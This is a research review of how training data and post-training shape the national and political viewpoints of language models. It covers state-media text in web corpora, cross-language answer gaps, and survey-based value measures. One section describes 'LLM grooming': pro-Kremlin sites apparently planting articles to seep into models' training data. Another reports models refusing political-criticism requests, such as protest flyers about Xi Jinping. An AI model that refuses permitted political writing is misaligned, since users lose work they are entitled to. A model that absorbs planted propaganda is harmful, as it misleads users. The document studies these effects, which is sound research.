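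Depending on the model, 43% to 78% of answers were about a country where the question's language is official. The share was higher for smaller languages (83% for Assamese, compared with 31% for English). Users would often want this. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found a similar pattern for legal and administrative questions, where the language predicts which country's institutions the model assumes. It also found that models often give a general answer or cover several countries unless the prompt requires them to choose one. The instruction to choose a place may therefore exaggerate how strongly models favor one country in ordinary use.

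Among other countries, Japan and the United States came up most often. Japan came first in five of the eight models and tied with the United States in a sixth. In 10,560 answers to English questions, Japan came up 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times. Japan was less prominent in answers about politics and history, the subjects that matter most for national viewpoints. The eight models include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are well behind current models, so newer ones may mention different countries most often.

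Earlier work mostly found an American default. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (2024), models linked statements that are true everywhere to the United States 6.8 times as often as to Kenya. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested for a default differently, by adding "I am from" and a country to a neutral conversation and counting how often the answer changed. If a model already assumed an American user, naming the United States should change the fewest answers, but this was not true of any model tested. The figures for individual countries are imprecise, but they too suggest that a model's default is more complicated than "American".

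To find out when the preference for Japan appears, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked eight other models the English questions before and after post-training. Mentions of Japan rose in every model, from an average of 148 per 1,320 questions to 341. The paper says that mentions of the United States rose sharply too, but by its own counts they rose in four models and fell in the other four. The averages for the United States, 299 before and 343 after, are also misleading because base models often gave no usable answer. Per 100 usable answers, mentions of Japan rose from about 14 to 26, while those of the United States fell from 28 to 26.

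Post-training can make a developer's own country more prominent in a model, even though Fernandez de Landa and colleagues emphasise that models from different countries become more alike at this stage. The smallest of the three Qwen models, which come from the Chinese company Alibaba, mentioned China 32 times before post-training and 310 times after it. Mentions also rose several-fold in the two larger Qwen models.

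Researchers can study OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, more closely because the institute also publishes versions from the middle of post-training. The table gives mentions per 100 usable answers, calculated from the paper's counts. The evenness score would be 1 if a model mentioned all its countries equally often.

| Model | Stage | Japan | United States | Evenness |
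|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Base model | 5 | 26 | 0.74 |
| | After instruction tuning | 32 | 17 | 0.66 |
| | Finished model | 37 | 13 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Base model | 5 | 8 | 0.84 |
| | After instruction tuning | 12 | 49 | 0.63 |
| | Finished model | 13 | 45 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Base model | 5 | 19 | 0.77 |
| | After instruction tuning | 28 | 30 | 0.65 |
| | Finished model | 17 | 29 | 0.71 |

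In all three models, most of the change happened during instruction tuning, and later training reversed it only partly or not at all. In raw counts, OLMo-3-7B mentioned Japan 35 times as a base model, 395 times after instruction tuning and 478 times at the end of training.

The comparison is weakened by a difference in prompts. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so theirs included two worked examples, each about a named country. The team discarded any answer that repeated one of those countries, and the base version of OLMo-3-7B gave no usable answer to 608 of the 1,320 questions. But when the team gave the finished OLMo models the base models' prompt, Japan and the United States remained prominent, so the prompt probably isn't the main cause.

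It is unclear why Japan stands out. India is the most common place in the cultural prompts of Dolci, the OLMo 3 instruction set that Sahu and colleagues tagged, so counting countries in the prompts would not have predicted the result. The example answers, which they did not tag, might explain it. Language models write many of these answers, so one model's tendency to use Japanese examples could spread to others, but neither team tested this.

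### Which stage sets a model's opinions

A change in what a model says about immigration or abortion is far more serious than a preference for Japanese examples. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how such opinions changed during post-training. They post-trained four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved copies throughout, and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 contested topics. GPT-4o then classified each answer's stance on the topic as supportive, opposed or neutral.

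Instruction tuning had a large effect early in training. Training a Llama base model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, made it 15 points more likely to support immigration and hardly more neutral. These shifts match the opinions in the datasets, where 72% of the relevant samples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The creators of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and had no particular opinions in mind.

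Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed opinions much less, though one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style and length and seldom in the position they take. UltraFeedback, one of the two, is also the preference dataset in the table of cultural shares. Raising its share of cultural prompts would probably have little effect on the national viewpoints a model expresses if both answers to each prompt took the same side.

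The team then built pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, a common method called direct preference optimisation raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points. When they marked the opposing answers as better, the model moved only part of the way towards opposing it. An older method, which penalises the model for moving away from its instruction-tuned version, had almost no effect in either direction.

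A developer could therefore spend months balancing A's and B's pages about the island, then lose the benefit by training the model on a few thousand example answers that never mention the dispute. If those answers avoid taking positions, the model may learn to do the same. But Bhatia and colleagues did not vary the pretraining text, so their experiments can't show how much of a base model's opinions would remain after training on a different instruction set.

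### Less disagreement within each country

Post-training also affects whether a model can reproduce disagreement among people in the same country. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models play World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries. Each of the 10,000 prompts described a real respondent in about 60 words, including age, sex, country, religion and broad values, and asked for that person's answer to one of six questions.

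For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the people's answers. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as spread out as the people's, and 0 means the model gives the same answer for everyone. The table shows how this ratio changes as the base model Llama 3.1 70B goes through Tulu 3, the Allen Institute's public post-training recipe, and then Ziaei's own training on survey answers.

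| Stage | Correct answers | Spread ratio, five Western countries | Spread ratio, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Preference training, then survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Instruction tuning removed about half of the spread in the answers and barely improved their accuracy. The spread shrank much more for Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria than for the Western countries. Training on survey answers raised accuracy but reduced the spread further. For Nigeria the ratio fell to 0.11, so the model gave nearly the same answers for 660 different people. The 57.9% accuracy is only 5.3 percentage points above the 52.6% that would come from always giving the most common answer to each question.

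One question asked whether it is ever justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The survey-trained model and GPT-4o both answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. On this question, the models lost the ability to record a view, which is different from endorsing it. An assistant that gives advice should condemn domestic violence, but a researcher using the survey-trained model to plan a campaign against it in Kenya would wrongly conclude that everyone there already thinks it is never justifiable.

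The ratio measures disagreement within a country and does not directly measure differences between countries, though on this question both the disagreement and the differences disappeared. A lower ratio is not always an error, because people with the same profile give different answers, and a model that made the best single guess for each profile would show less spread than the real population. Ziaei estimates that such a model would have an average ratio of about 0.31. The ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya fell below the estimates for those countries, while the ratios for Western countries stayed well above theirs.

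Some of the base model's spread must be noise, since its answers varied more than people's do. But it also came closest of all the models to the real distribution, which random scatter alone would not achieve. A smaller Qwen model showed almost no regional gap before or after training on the survey, so the gap isn't universal.

### Missing or hidden

Two things could explain why a finished model rarely expresses a country's viewpoints. The training data may contain too few of them, or the model may have learned them in pretraining and later become less likely to express them. The subtitle of *The Culture Funnel*, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data", suggests the first explanation. The paper's counts show plenty of cultural text in pretraining but little in later training, which fits the second explanation at least as well. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much a model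 forgets or overwrites in post-training.

A better prompt or a different set of example answers should be enough to bring out viewpoints that are hidden in the model. If the viewpoints are missing, the developer has to add training text, because prompts and labels can't bring them out.

The tagging experiment in *The Culture Funnel* added information to the training set without adding examples. The team translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 other languages and trained a base model with 3.35 billion parameters on the result. In one version, they added tags for culture, place, subject and task to the prompts and to the start of the answers, leaving out many at random so that the model would also learn to work without them.

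| Test | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd (is this behaviour acceptable in a given country?) | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| NormAd, when the model reasons before answering | 68.6 | 64.7 |
| BLEnD (facts about everyday life in a country) | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| BBQ (avoiding stereotypes) | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| Global MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 55.1 | 55.1 |

The tags helped the model judge manners when it answered at once, but made it worse when it reasoned first. They did not improve its knowledge of everyday life. These results roughly fit the idea that tags help a model use knowledge it already has but can't supply knowledge it lacks. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be chance. Unlike the source labels in MAPLE, the tags describe what a prompt is about, so the experiment can't show whether post-training labels would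 teach a model to recognize whose view a text expresses.

The team also trained a finished model further on only the cultural samples, about 15% of the set. Its NormAd score rose by 0.2 points and its mathematics score fell by 5. Sahu and colleagues suggest that text written specifically to teach culture may work better than samples picked from a general dataset. Cohere's blog post *The Culture Funnel* (2026) also recommends gathering text from the communities concerned, but concedes that this is expensive on a large scale.

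There is also evidence inside the models that viewpoints are hidden. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), a simple classifier that read the internal activity of Google's Gemma-2-9B scored 53.2% at identifying which of 22 countries a cultural statement came from, compared with 4.5% by chance. Yet when prompts didn't specify a country, 60% of responses were closest to the United States or Britain. The classifier's score is weak evidence that the model has learned national viewpoints, because recognising that a statement is about Thailand is much easier than explaining a Thai point of view.

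Ziaei's results are stronger evidence, at least for large models. The base version of Llama gave answers with enough spread for the seven non-Western countries, but lost that spread in the first stage of post-training. Prompting could restore some spread in GPT-4o. When Ziaei asked for the probability of every possible answer and then drew one at random, the ratio on the question about wife-beating rose from 0 to 1.02. But the share of correct answers on all six questions fell from 51.2% to 39.5%, and the model's answers now showed too much disagreement on questions where people mostly agree. Choosing answers more randomly, without changing the prompt, made almost no difference to the survey-trained models.

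For smaller countries and languages, there is good evidence that knowledge is missing too. Sahu and colleagues tested a finished version of their small model on BLEnD. In English, it answered 63% of the questions about the United States correctly and 31% of those about Ethiopia. In Amharic, its score on Ethiopia fell to 12%. Prompting could recover at most the difference between the two Ethiopian scores, because the model could not answer the remaining questions even in English. Post-training for a region doesn't guarantee a change in values either. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic speakers, did not move towards Arab countries' values on a survey.

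These results suggest that a large model has often learned about disagreement in a well-documented country and stopped expressing it, while a small model may never have learned much about a poorly documented one. A developer can test which problem applies to the island by giving the base model the opening of an editorial from one of B's newspapers. If the model continues with B's treaties and maps, it has learned B's case, and example answers that set out both sides should be enough to get the finished assistant to present it. If it continues with vague patriotism, example answers would teach the assistant to imitate B's tone without knowing B's reasons, so the developer needs more of B's text or a search tool that can find it. Outsiders can run this check on OLMo and other open base models, but not on a commercial model whose developer releases only the finished version.

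## Government-controlled media traced from the corpus to the answer

Researchers need indirect evidence to find out whether a government's position has influenced a commercial model's answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gathered such evidence in *State media control influences large language models*, which reports five studies on China and one on 37 other countries. Together, the studies make the strongest case so far that developers who include a country's text in training data may also bring in its government's position.

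Their main subject is state-coordinated media, meaning articles that a government scripts or selects, whichever outlet prints them. State-controlled media is broader and covers everything in outlets whose editorial line a government controls.

### Copied passages in Chinese web text

Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, which has 189 million Chinese documents, for passages from two collections of state-coordinated text. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier project had traced to government scripts. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

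They cut each document into overlapping sequences of five words. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, their similarity score is

shared sequences / √(sequences in document 1 × sequences in document 2)

A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. For example, a state article with 500 sequences and a web page with 2,000 would have to share at least 200 sequences, which is 40% of the article. Two assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One found copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

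3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among pages that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% and was highest for plenums of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the average rate.

The 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's original pages. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, state-coordinated text still had 12 times as many matches.

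A page can match without being propaganda. Most matching pages share only some passages with a state article, and a page criticizing an official speech could match if it quotes the speech at length. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so most of this text had spread well beyond the outlets that first published it.

### Phrases that commercial models complete

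Commercial developers might have filtered such text out, so the team looked for traces of it in finished models. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated text from other Chinese web text, and about as many typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and counted how many single-character edits it would take to turn the model's continuation into the real ending. They considered a phrase memorised if that number was less than 40% of the length.

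Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary phrases. A model is unlikely to guess an ending of ten words, so the completed phrases were probably in the training text. The state phrases were also less predictable than the ordinary ones, so the models probably did not complete them just because they were easier to guess. But this test can't show that a model adopted the opinions in the text, because it could have learned the same phrases from articles that quote them to criticise them.

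The team has since repeated this test on newer models. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports higher rates for newer and larger models. The prompts may explain part of the increase, since the team instructed only the new models to continue the text without comment.

### Adding scripted news to a model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They chose it because its original training text contained very little Chinese. They made three versions, each trained on up to 64,000 Chinese documents:

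- The first learned from news articles that the government had scripted.
- The second learned from unscripted articles in state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length.
- The third learned from other Chinese web pages of similar length.

All three then received the same English instruction tuning. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the instruction tuning. If the extra text had no effect, each version would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

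After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the first version gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two versions also shifted in that direction, but less. Chinese text in general therefore explains part of the shift, but the scripts add more to it than ordinary state-controlled coverage of similar events does.

The difference can be large, as in the answers to "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the version trained on general web pages answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy.

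The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. It may also overstate the effect in a commercial model. Waight and colleagues point out that Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles at the end of its pretraining, and that later text tends to influence a model more. In a commercial training run, the same articles would be scattered among billions of other documents. The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 and with Chinese instruction tuning, but these checks don't remove the timing problem.

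The scripted news affected answers in Chinese most. It also affected answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, whose writing systems share some tokens with Chinese. If commercial models have learned from similar text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in Chinese and English

The team tested this prediction by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them couldn't tell which language each had come from. The assistants then chose the answer that reflected better on its subject. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on questions about China, but 52.8% of the time on questions about other subjects, which is no different from chance.

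The team extended the test to 828 questions about six countries, using language models as judges. For questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The gap was wider for each company's larger model.

Patriotism is another possible explanation, though probably not the whole one. Chinese speakers may write warmly about their country without any instruction from the government, and a model would learn that too. But in several models, answers to Chinese prompts were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, with no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Patriotism wouldn't obviously make answers more favourable to North Korea, but a media system that follows Beijing's foreign policy might.

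The test measures only how far the answers in the two languages differ. It can't show which answer is more accurate, since English web text has its own slants.

The fifth study replaced the team's questions with 822 real ChatGPT queries in Chinese that mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese. In a sample of Chinese users' political queries, half were requests for a text such as a school essay or a work document. Some of these texts probably end up online, where they can become training data for the next model.

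All of these models are now obsolete, so the team reran the test on models that were current when the paper came out in May 2026. *Model Audit* covers GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, among others, and uses a panel of six models as judges. Every model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. Unlike the original study, the rerun left out questions that a model refused in either language, which removed almost a quarter of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

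A small gap between a model's answers in different languages does not prove that the model is free of a government's influence. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed only a small gap because its English answers were also strongly favourable to China. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. A company could also hide the gap by translating every question into English before the model answers it. Chinese users would then get answers based mostly on English text, which would replace one country's slant with another's.

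### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern elsewhere. The team chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their official language's speakers, so that one government's media policy would affect most of the text in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index.

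The less free a country's press, the more favourable the local-language answers tended to be. In the countries with the freest media, they were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so, which may be because critical news attracts readers in a competitive press. The pattern was even clearer in the rerun with newer models, for which Messing (2026), one of the paper's authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries.

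A correlation between countries can have other causes. For example, countries with a free press tend to be richer and to have more text online. The team also asked about the United States and China in each local language. The pattern did not appear, which rules out the possibility that these languages produce more favorable answers about every government. The results also held with several other measures of press freedom, and mostly held when the comparison language was Spanish or Chinese.

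Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each of the six studies could have other explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits them all. The two main limits they name are that their collections capture only part of what the Chinese state does to its media, and that nobody can compare a commercial model with a copy that never learned from state-influenced text. Co-author Margaret Roberts says in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the findings don't show companies trying to please governments, or governments controlling their media with chatbots in mind.

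The team expects an institution to influence models most when it produces a large amount of text of a particular kind, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mostly in one country. The second condition fits Krestnikov's results on consistent errors. None of these conditions requires the institution to be a government. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, the team found signs that public health agencies influence models in the same way.

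A model may also apply a government's restrictions without having learned its opinions. In a test run from Australia by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, ten models refused 34% of requests for political criticism in five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% in five freer countries. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. When Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused a request about Xi, its stated reason was that criticism of leaders could be illegal in China. This looks more like the result of cautious post-training combined with knowledge of foreign law than of state media in the corpus. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can avoid the problem.

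### State media in smaller languages

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* shows that some smaller languages lack the large amount of other web text that dilutes official articles in Chinese. The study, published in October 2026, matched a database of state media outlets to the web addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb2. It collected 118 million articles from 136 countries and classed each outlet as controlled or editorially independent. The independent group includes public broadcasters such as the BBC.

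| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Of these, controlled | Of these, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 0% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% | 0% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 1.6% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 97.4% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 9.0% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% | 4.2% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% | 24.7% |

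Where the last two columns don't add up to 100%, the database had no label for some outlets. Even without the unlabelled pages, controlled outlets supplied about 10% of all Uyghur web text. These outlets may not all be Chinese, because "controlled" also covers American government broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, which has long published in Uyghur and criticised Beijing. A state's media can also be important in a language spoken mostly in other countries, as with Hausa. Nigeria's state media count as controlled, so most of the Hausa pages probably come from foreign broadcasters such as the BBC and Germany's Deutsche Welle.

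The 0.2% for Chinese is only about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two corpora differ, and the dataset counts pages on state outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied passages on any site. So the figures for other languages may also miss much official text.

### Independent publishers leave the corpus

In English, state media are a tiny part of the web, but their makeup has changed. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state media pages in the first crawl of 2013 and 93% in mid-2025. Over the same period, all state media fell from 0.36% of pages to 0.19%. Multiplying these figures gives each group's share of the whole corpus:

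| Crawl | All state media | Controlled outlets | Independent outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.36% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| Early 2017 | 0.6% | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| Mid-2025 | 0.19% | 0.18% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets had only a slightly larger share of the corpus in 2025 than in 2013, while the share of independent outlets fell about twentyfold. The study traces the first shift, in 2016, to controlled pages more than doubling. It attributes the second, which began in 2024, to publishers opting out of web crawlers, because the number of independent pages fell several-fold while that of controlled pages changed far less.

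The percentages depend on which year's outlet labels are used. The study applies labels from 2025 to every year, although an outlet's independence can change. In 2025, the database moved the agency that oversees Voice of America and Radio Free Asia from independent to controlled, so a 2013 Voice of America article now counts as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82% instead, and the share of independent outlets, calculated as in the table, still falls about sevenfold.

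These counts leave out privately owned newspapers, so they don't show the balance of English news as a whole. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable news sites were far more likely than misinformation sites to opt out of AI crawling. Publishers have good reasons to opt out, such as protecting the income they get from readers. Governments that fund media to spread a message have the opposite incentive and seldom charge for access. If developers respect the opt-outs and change nothing else, a corpus can tilt towards government-funded media even when no government publishes more.

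The balance is especially uneven on some disputes. To compare how each side covers the war in Ukraine, the study gathered 215,984 English articles from Russian-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, a ratio of 53 to 1. In the two countries' own languages, the ratio was less than 2 to 1. The English articles describe the same events in incompatible terms, with Russian outlets writing that Crimea "rejoined" Russia and Ukrainian outlets writing that Russia annexed it.

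### Searching state media for an answer

The same study tested what happens when a model searches state media before it answers. It used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, and each question asked the model to choose which country a territory belongs to. Four models answered under three conditions: without search, with passages from Wikipedia, and with passages from state media. Some state media searches covered only outlets from the country whose language the question was in, while others covered outlets from all the countries that claim the territory.

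The study measured how much the answers favoured each language's country by comparing them with a reference answer based on Wikipedia:

bias = (C − N) / N

C is the share of answers that match the reference when the question is in the language of the country that controls the territory, and N is the share in the other claimants' languages. If 80% match in the controlling country's language and 40% in the others, the bias is 100%.

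Bias rose most when the search returned one country's English-language state media. It exceeded 100% for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. Articles in the country's own language had a weaker effect. This may be because governments argue their case more forcefully to foreigners, or because the models follow English passages more readily. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

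Pooling the claimants' media made every model's answers more consistent across languages, but it also produced the lowest agreement with the reference answers, which is the study's measure of accuracy. State media reduced this agreement in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2, while Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8. Wikipedia had an advantage because the reference answers also come from Wikipedia. The models are also old and fairly weak, and newer ones might weigh the passages better. Still, supplying both sides' official articles seems to reduce partisanship, though it doesn't necessarily help a model get the facts right.

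### Text planted for models

Most state media existed before chatbots, but the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites was probably meant for them. The tactic became known as "LLM grooming". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites, of which about 40 are in Russian and have addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. According to Meduza (2025), the network only republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites a count of more than 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024.

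Researchers disagree about whether it works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. But *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation. Another 2025 article, from the University of Technology Sydney, asks whether the alarm is a moral panic.

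The two tests may be compatible. In the second, 8% of answers referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. Most of these references came in answers to questions on which reputable sites had published little, which the study calls data voids. Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, argues that the results are consistent because propaganda has its greatest effect where nothing else is available. It also notes that NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its method, while the academics ran every prompt four times on different computers in Manchester and Bern.

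Neither test can show whether the network changed the models' training, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a planted article it was never trained on. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The audit found pages from the network in Common Crawl, along with signs that models had ingested them. It also found pages from Glassbridge, a group of companies that run fake news sites favourable to Beijing. These findings show that planted text can reach a corpus, but not how much it changes the models' answers. Measuring that would require an experiment like the one with scripted Chinese news, training some models with the planted pages and others without them.

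The conditions Waight and colleagues propose suggest the effect would vary by language. The Pravda network publishes many articles and often repeats the same content. In English, these articles are mixed with an enormous amount of other text, and deduplication should remove many of the near-copies. In a small language with little online news, a few thousand translated articles could make up much of what a model reads about the war in Ukraine. Openly run outlets may matter more than disguised ones, at least in English. FineWeb's English crawls contain 8.26 million pages from Russian state media, counting repeated captures of the same page.

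### Removal, labels or more independent text

The developers of TildeOpen, an open model for European languages, excluded websites under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language text by topic. They argue that Russian law suppresses other views on some subjects, so the remaining text reflects a single state-approved position rather than a social consensus. That is a good reason not to treat the text as a sample of Russian opinion. But a filter by language and topic will also remove work by exiled Russian journalists unless the developer makes an exception.

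Lists of websites are the easiest way to remove official text, and they work well enough for networks like Pravda but badly for recirculated text. In CulturaX, a list of known government and news sites would miss 88% of the pages that match state-coordinated articles. A developer could search for copied passages instead, as Waight and colleagues did, but this requires a large collection of the official originals. Removing every match would also remove almost a quarter of the Chinese pages that mention Central Committee plenums, including some that quote the Party to criticise it.

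In small languages, removing government-controlled media can make the model less fluent as well as exclude a viewpoint. It would delete about a tenth of all Uyghur web text, and much of the deleted text may be harmless reporting on sport or farming. Filtering also cannot restore what censorship kept people from publishing. Even after the team excluded state-coordinated text, training on general Chinese web pages made Llama 2 more favourable to the government.

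Labels would keep the official text and let the model learn whose it is. A web address at the top of each page would do this for articles on Xinhua's own site, but when the same passage appeared on a local company's blog, the model would learn to attribute the government's words to the company. A more useful label would mark pages that share long passages with a state article, which the matching method can detect. Researchers could test this cheaply by repeating the Llama 2 experiment with a label on every scripted article, then checking whether the model still calls China a democracy when a question has no label. The experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues don't settle this, because they mainly tested local facts.

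The third option is to add independent text in the same language. This helps fill the data voids in which propaganda spreads, and nobody has to decide which official articles to delete. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) provides some indirect support. It tested open models on Russian disinformation and found that corpus makeup, language coverage and prompt format mattered more than the culture a model nominally came from.

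The amount of independent text needed to offset controlled media differs greatly between languages. FineWeb2 contains about 166,000 Uyghur pages, of which roughly 17,000 come from controlled outlets, so an archive of 17,000 independent articles would match them page for page. In Chinese, a developer would have to double the number of pages on Party plenums to halve the share of state-coordinated text among them. Repeating existing independent pages could have the same effect, but Longpre and colleagues found that repeated text loses value.

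Adding independent text works best alongside labels and post-training that teaches the model to attribute claims and avoid false balance, because the text alone would not settle matters of fact.

A developer also has to find the text. Government data programmes can supply large archives, but these may contain more of the government's side. Exiled newspapers, public broadcasters and local reporters have much of what is missing, but many of the larger publishers now block crawlers. To get their articles back into a corpus, a developer would have to negotiate terms, including payment. For a language as small as Uyghur, the cost would be trivial compared with that of training a large model.

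## Surveys put to models: whose values do they express

The tests of state media influence measured how favourably a model describes a government. Countries also differ over religion, marriage, punishment and what children owe their parents, and pollsters have already asked people in much of the world about these subjects. Researchers can ask a model the same questions and see which country's answers are closest to the model's.

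### From questionnaire to score

People in any country disagree, so researchers need a distribution of answers from the model rather than a single answer. They can read the probability that the model assigns to each option, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes an earlier comparison in which the estimated percentages came closest to real opinion. Models that could describe a group's opinions often failed to reproduce them when answering as individual members of the group.

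Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used the probabilities. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they scored the match between a model and a country as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance:

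similarity = 1 − √( ½ Σ_i p_i log₂(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ_i q_i log₂(q_i/m_i) )

Here p_i is the model's probability for option i, q_i is the share of the country's respondents who chose it, and m_i is the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, the score is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no option in common. A country's overall score is the average over the questions its people answered.

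Suppose a model answers yes with a probability of 90%, and 50% of a country's people say yes. The averages are 0.7 for yes and 0.3 for no, so the two sums are

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) = 0.168

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3) = 0.126

Half of each adds up to 0.147. The square root of that is 0.38, and the similarity is 0.62.

The country with the highest similarity score may still be a poor match for the model. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the model's similarity is 0.55 with the United States and 0.22 with Russia, but its answers show almost none of the disagreement among Americans.

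The score can also make a model that splits its answers evenly look moderately representative of everyone. Such a model gets 0.62 both with a country where 90% say yes and with one where 90% say no. The formula also ignores the order of the options, so a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as much as a shift to "strongly disagree". Czolgowski and Iyasele use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match the other.

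### The Western default

Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model, trained mostly on English text and on ratings by North Americans. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

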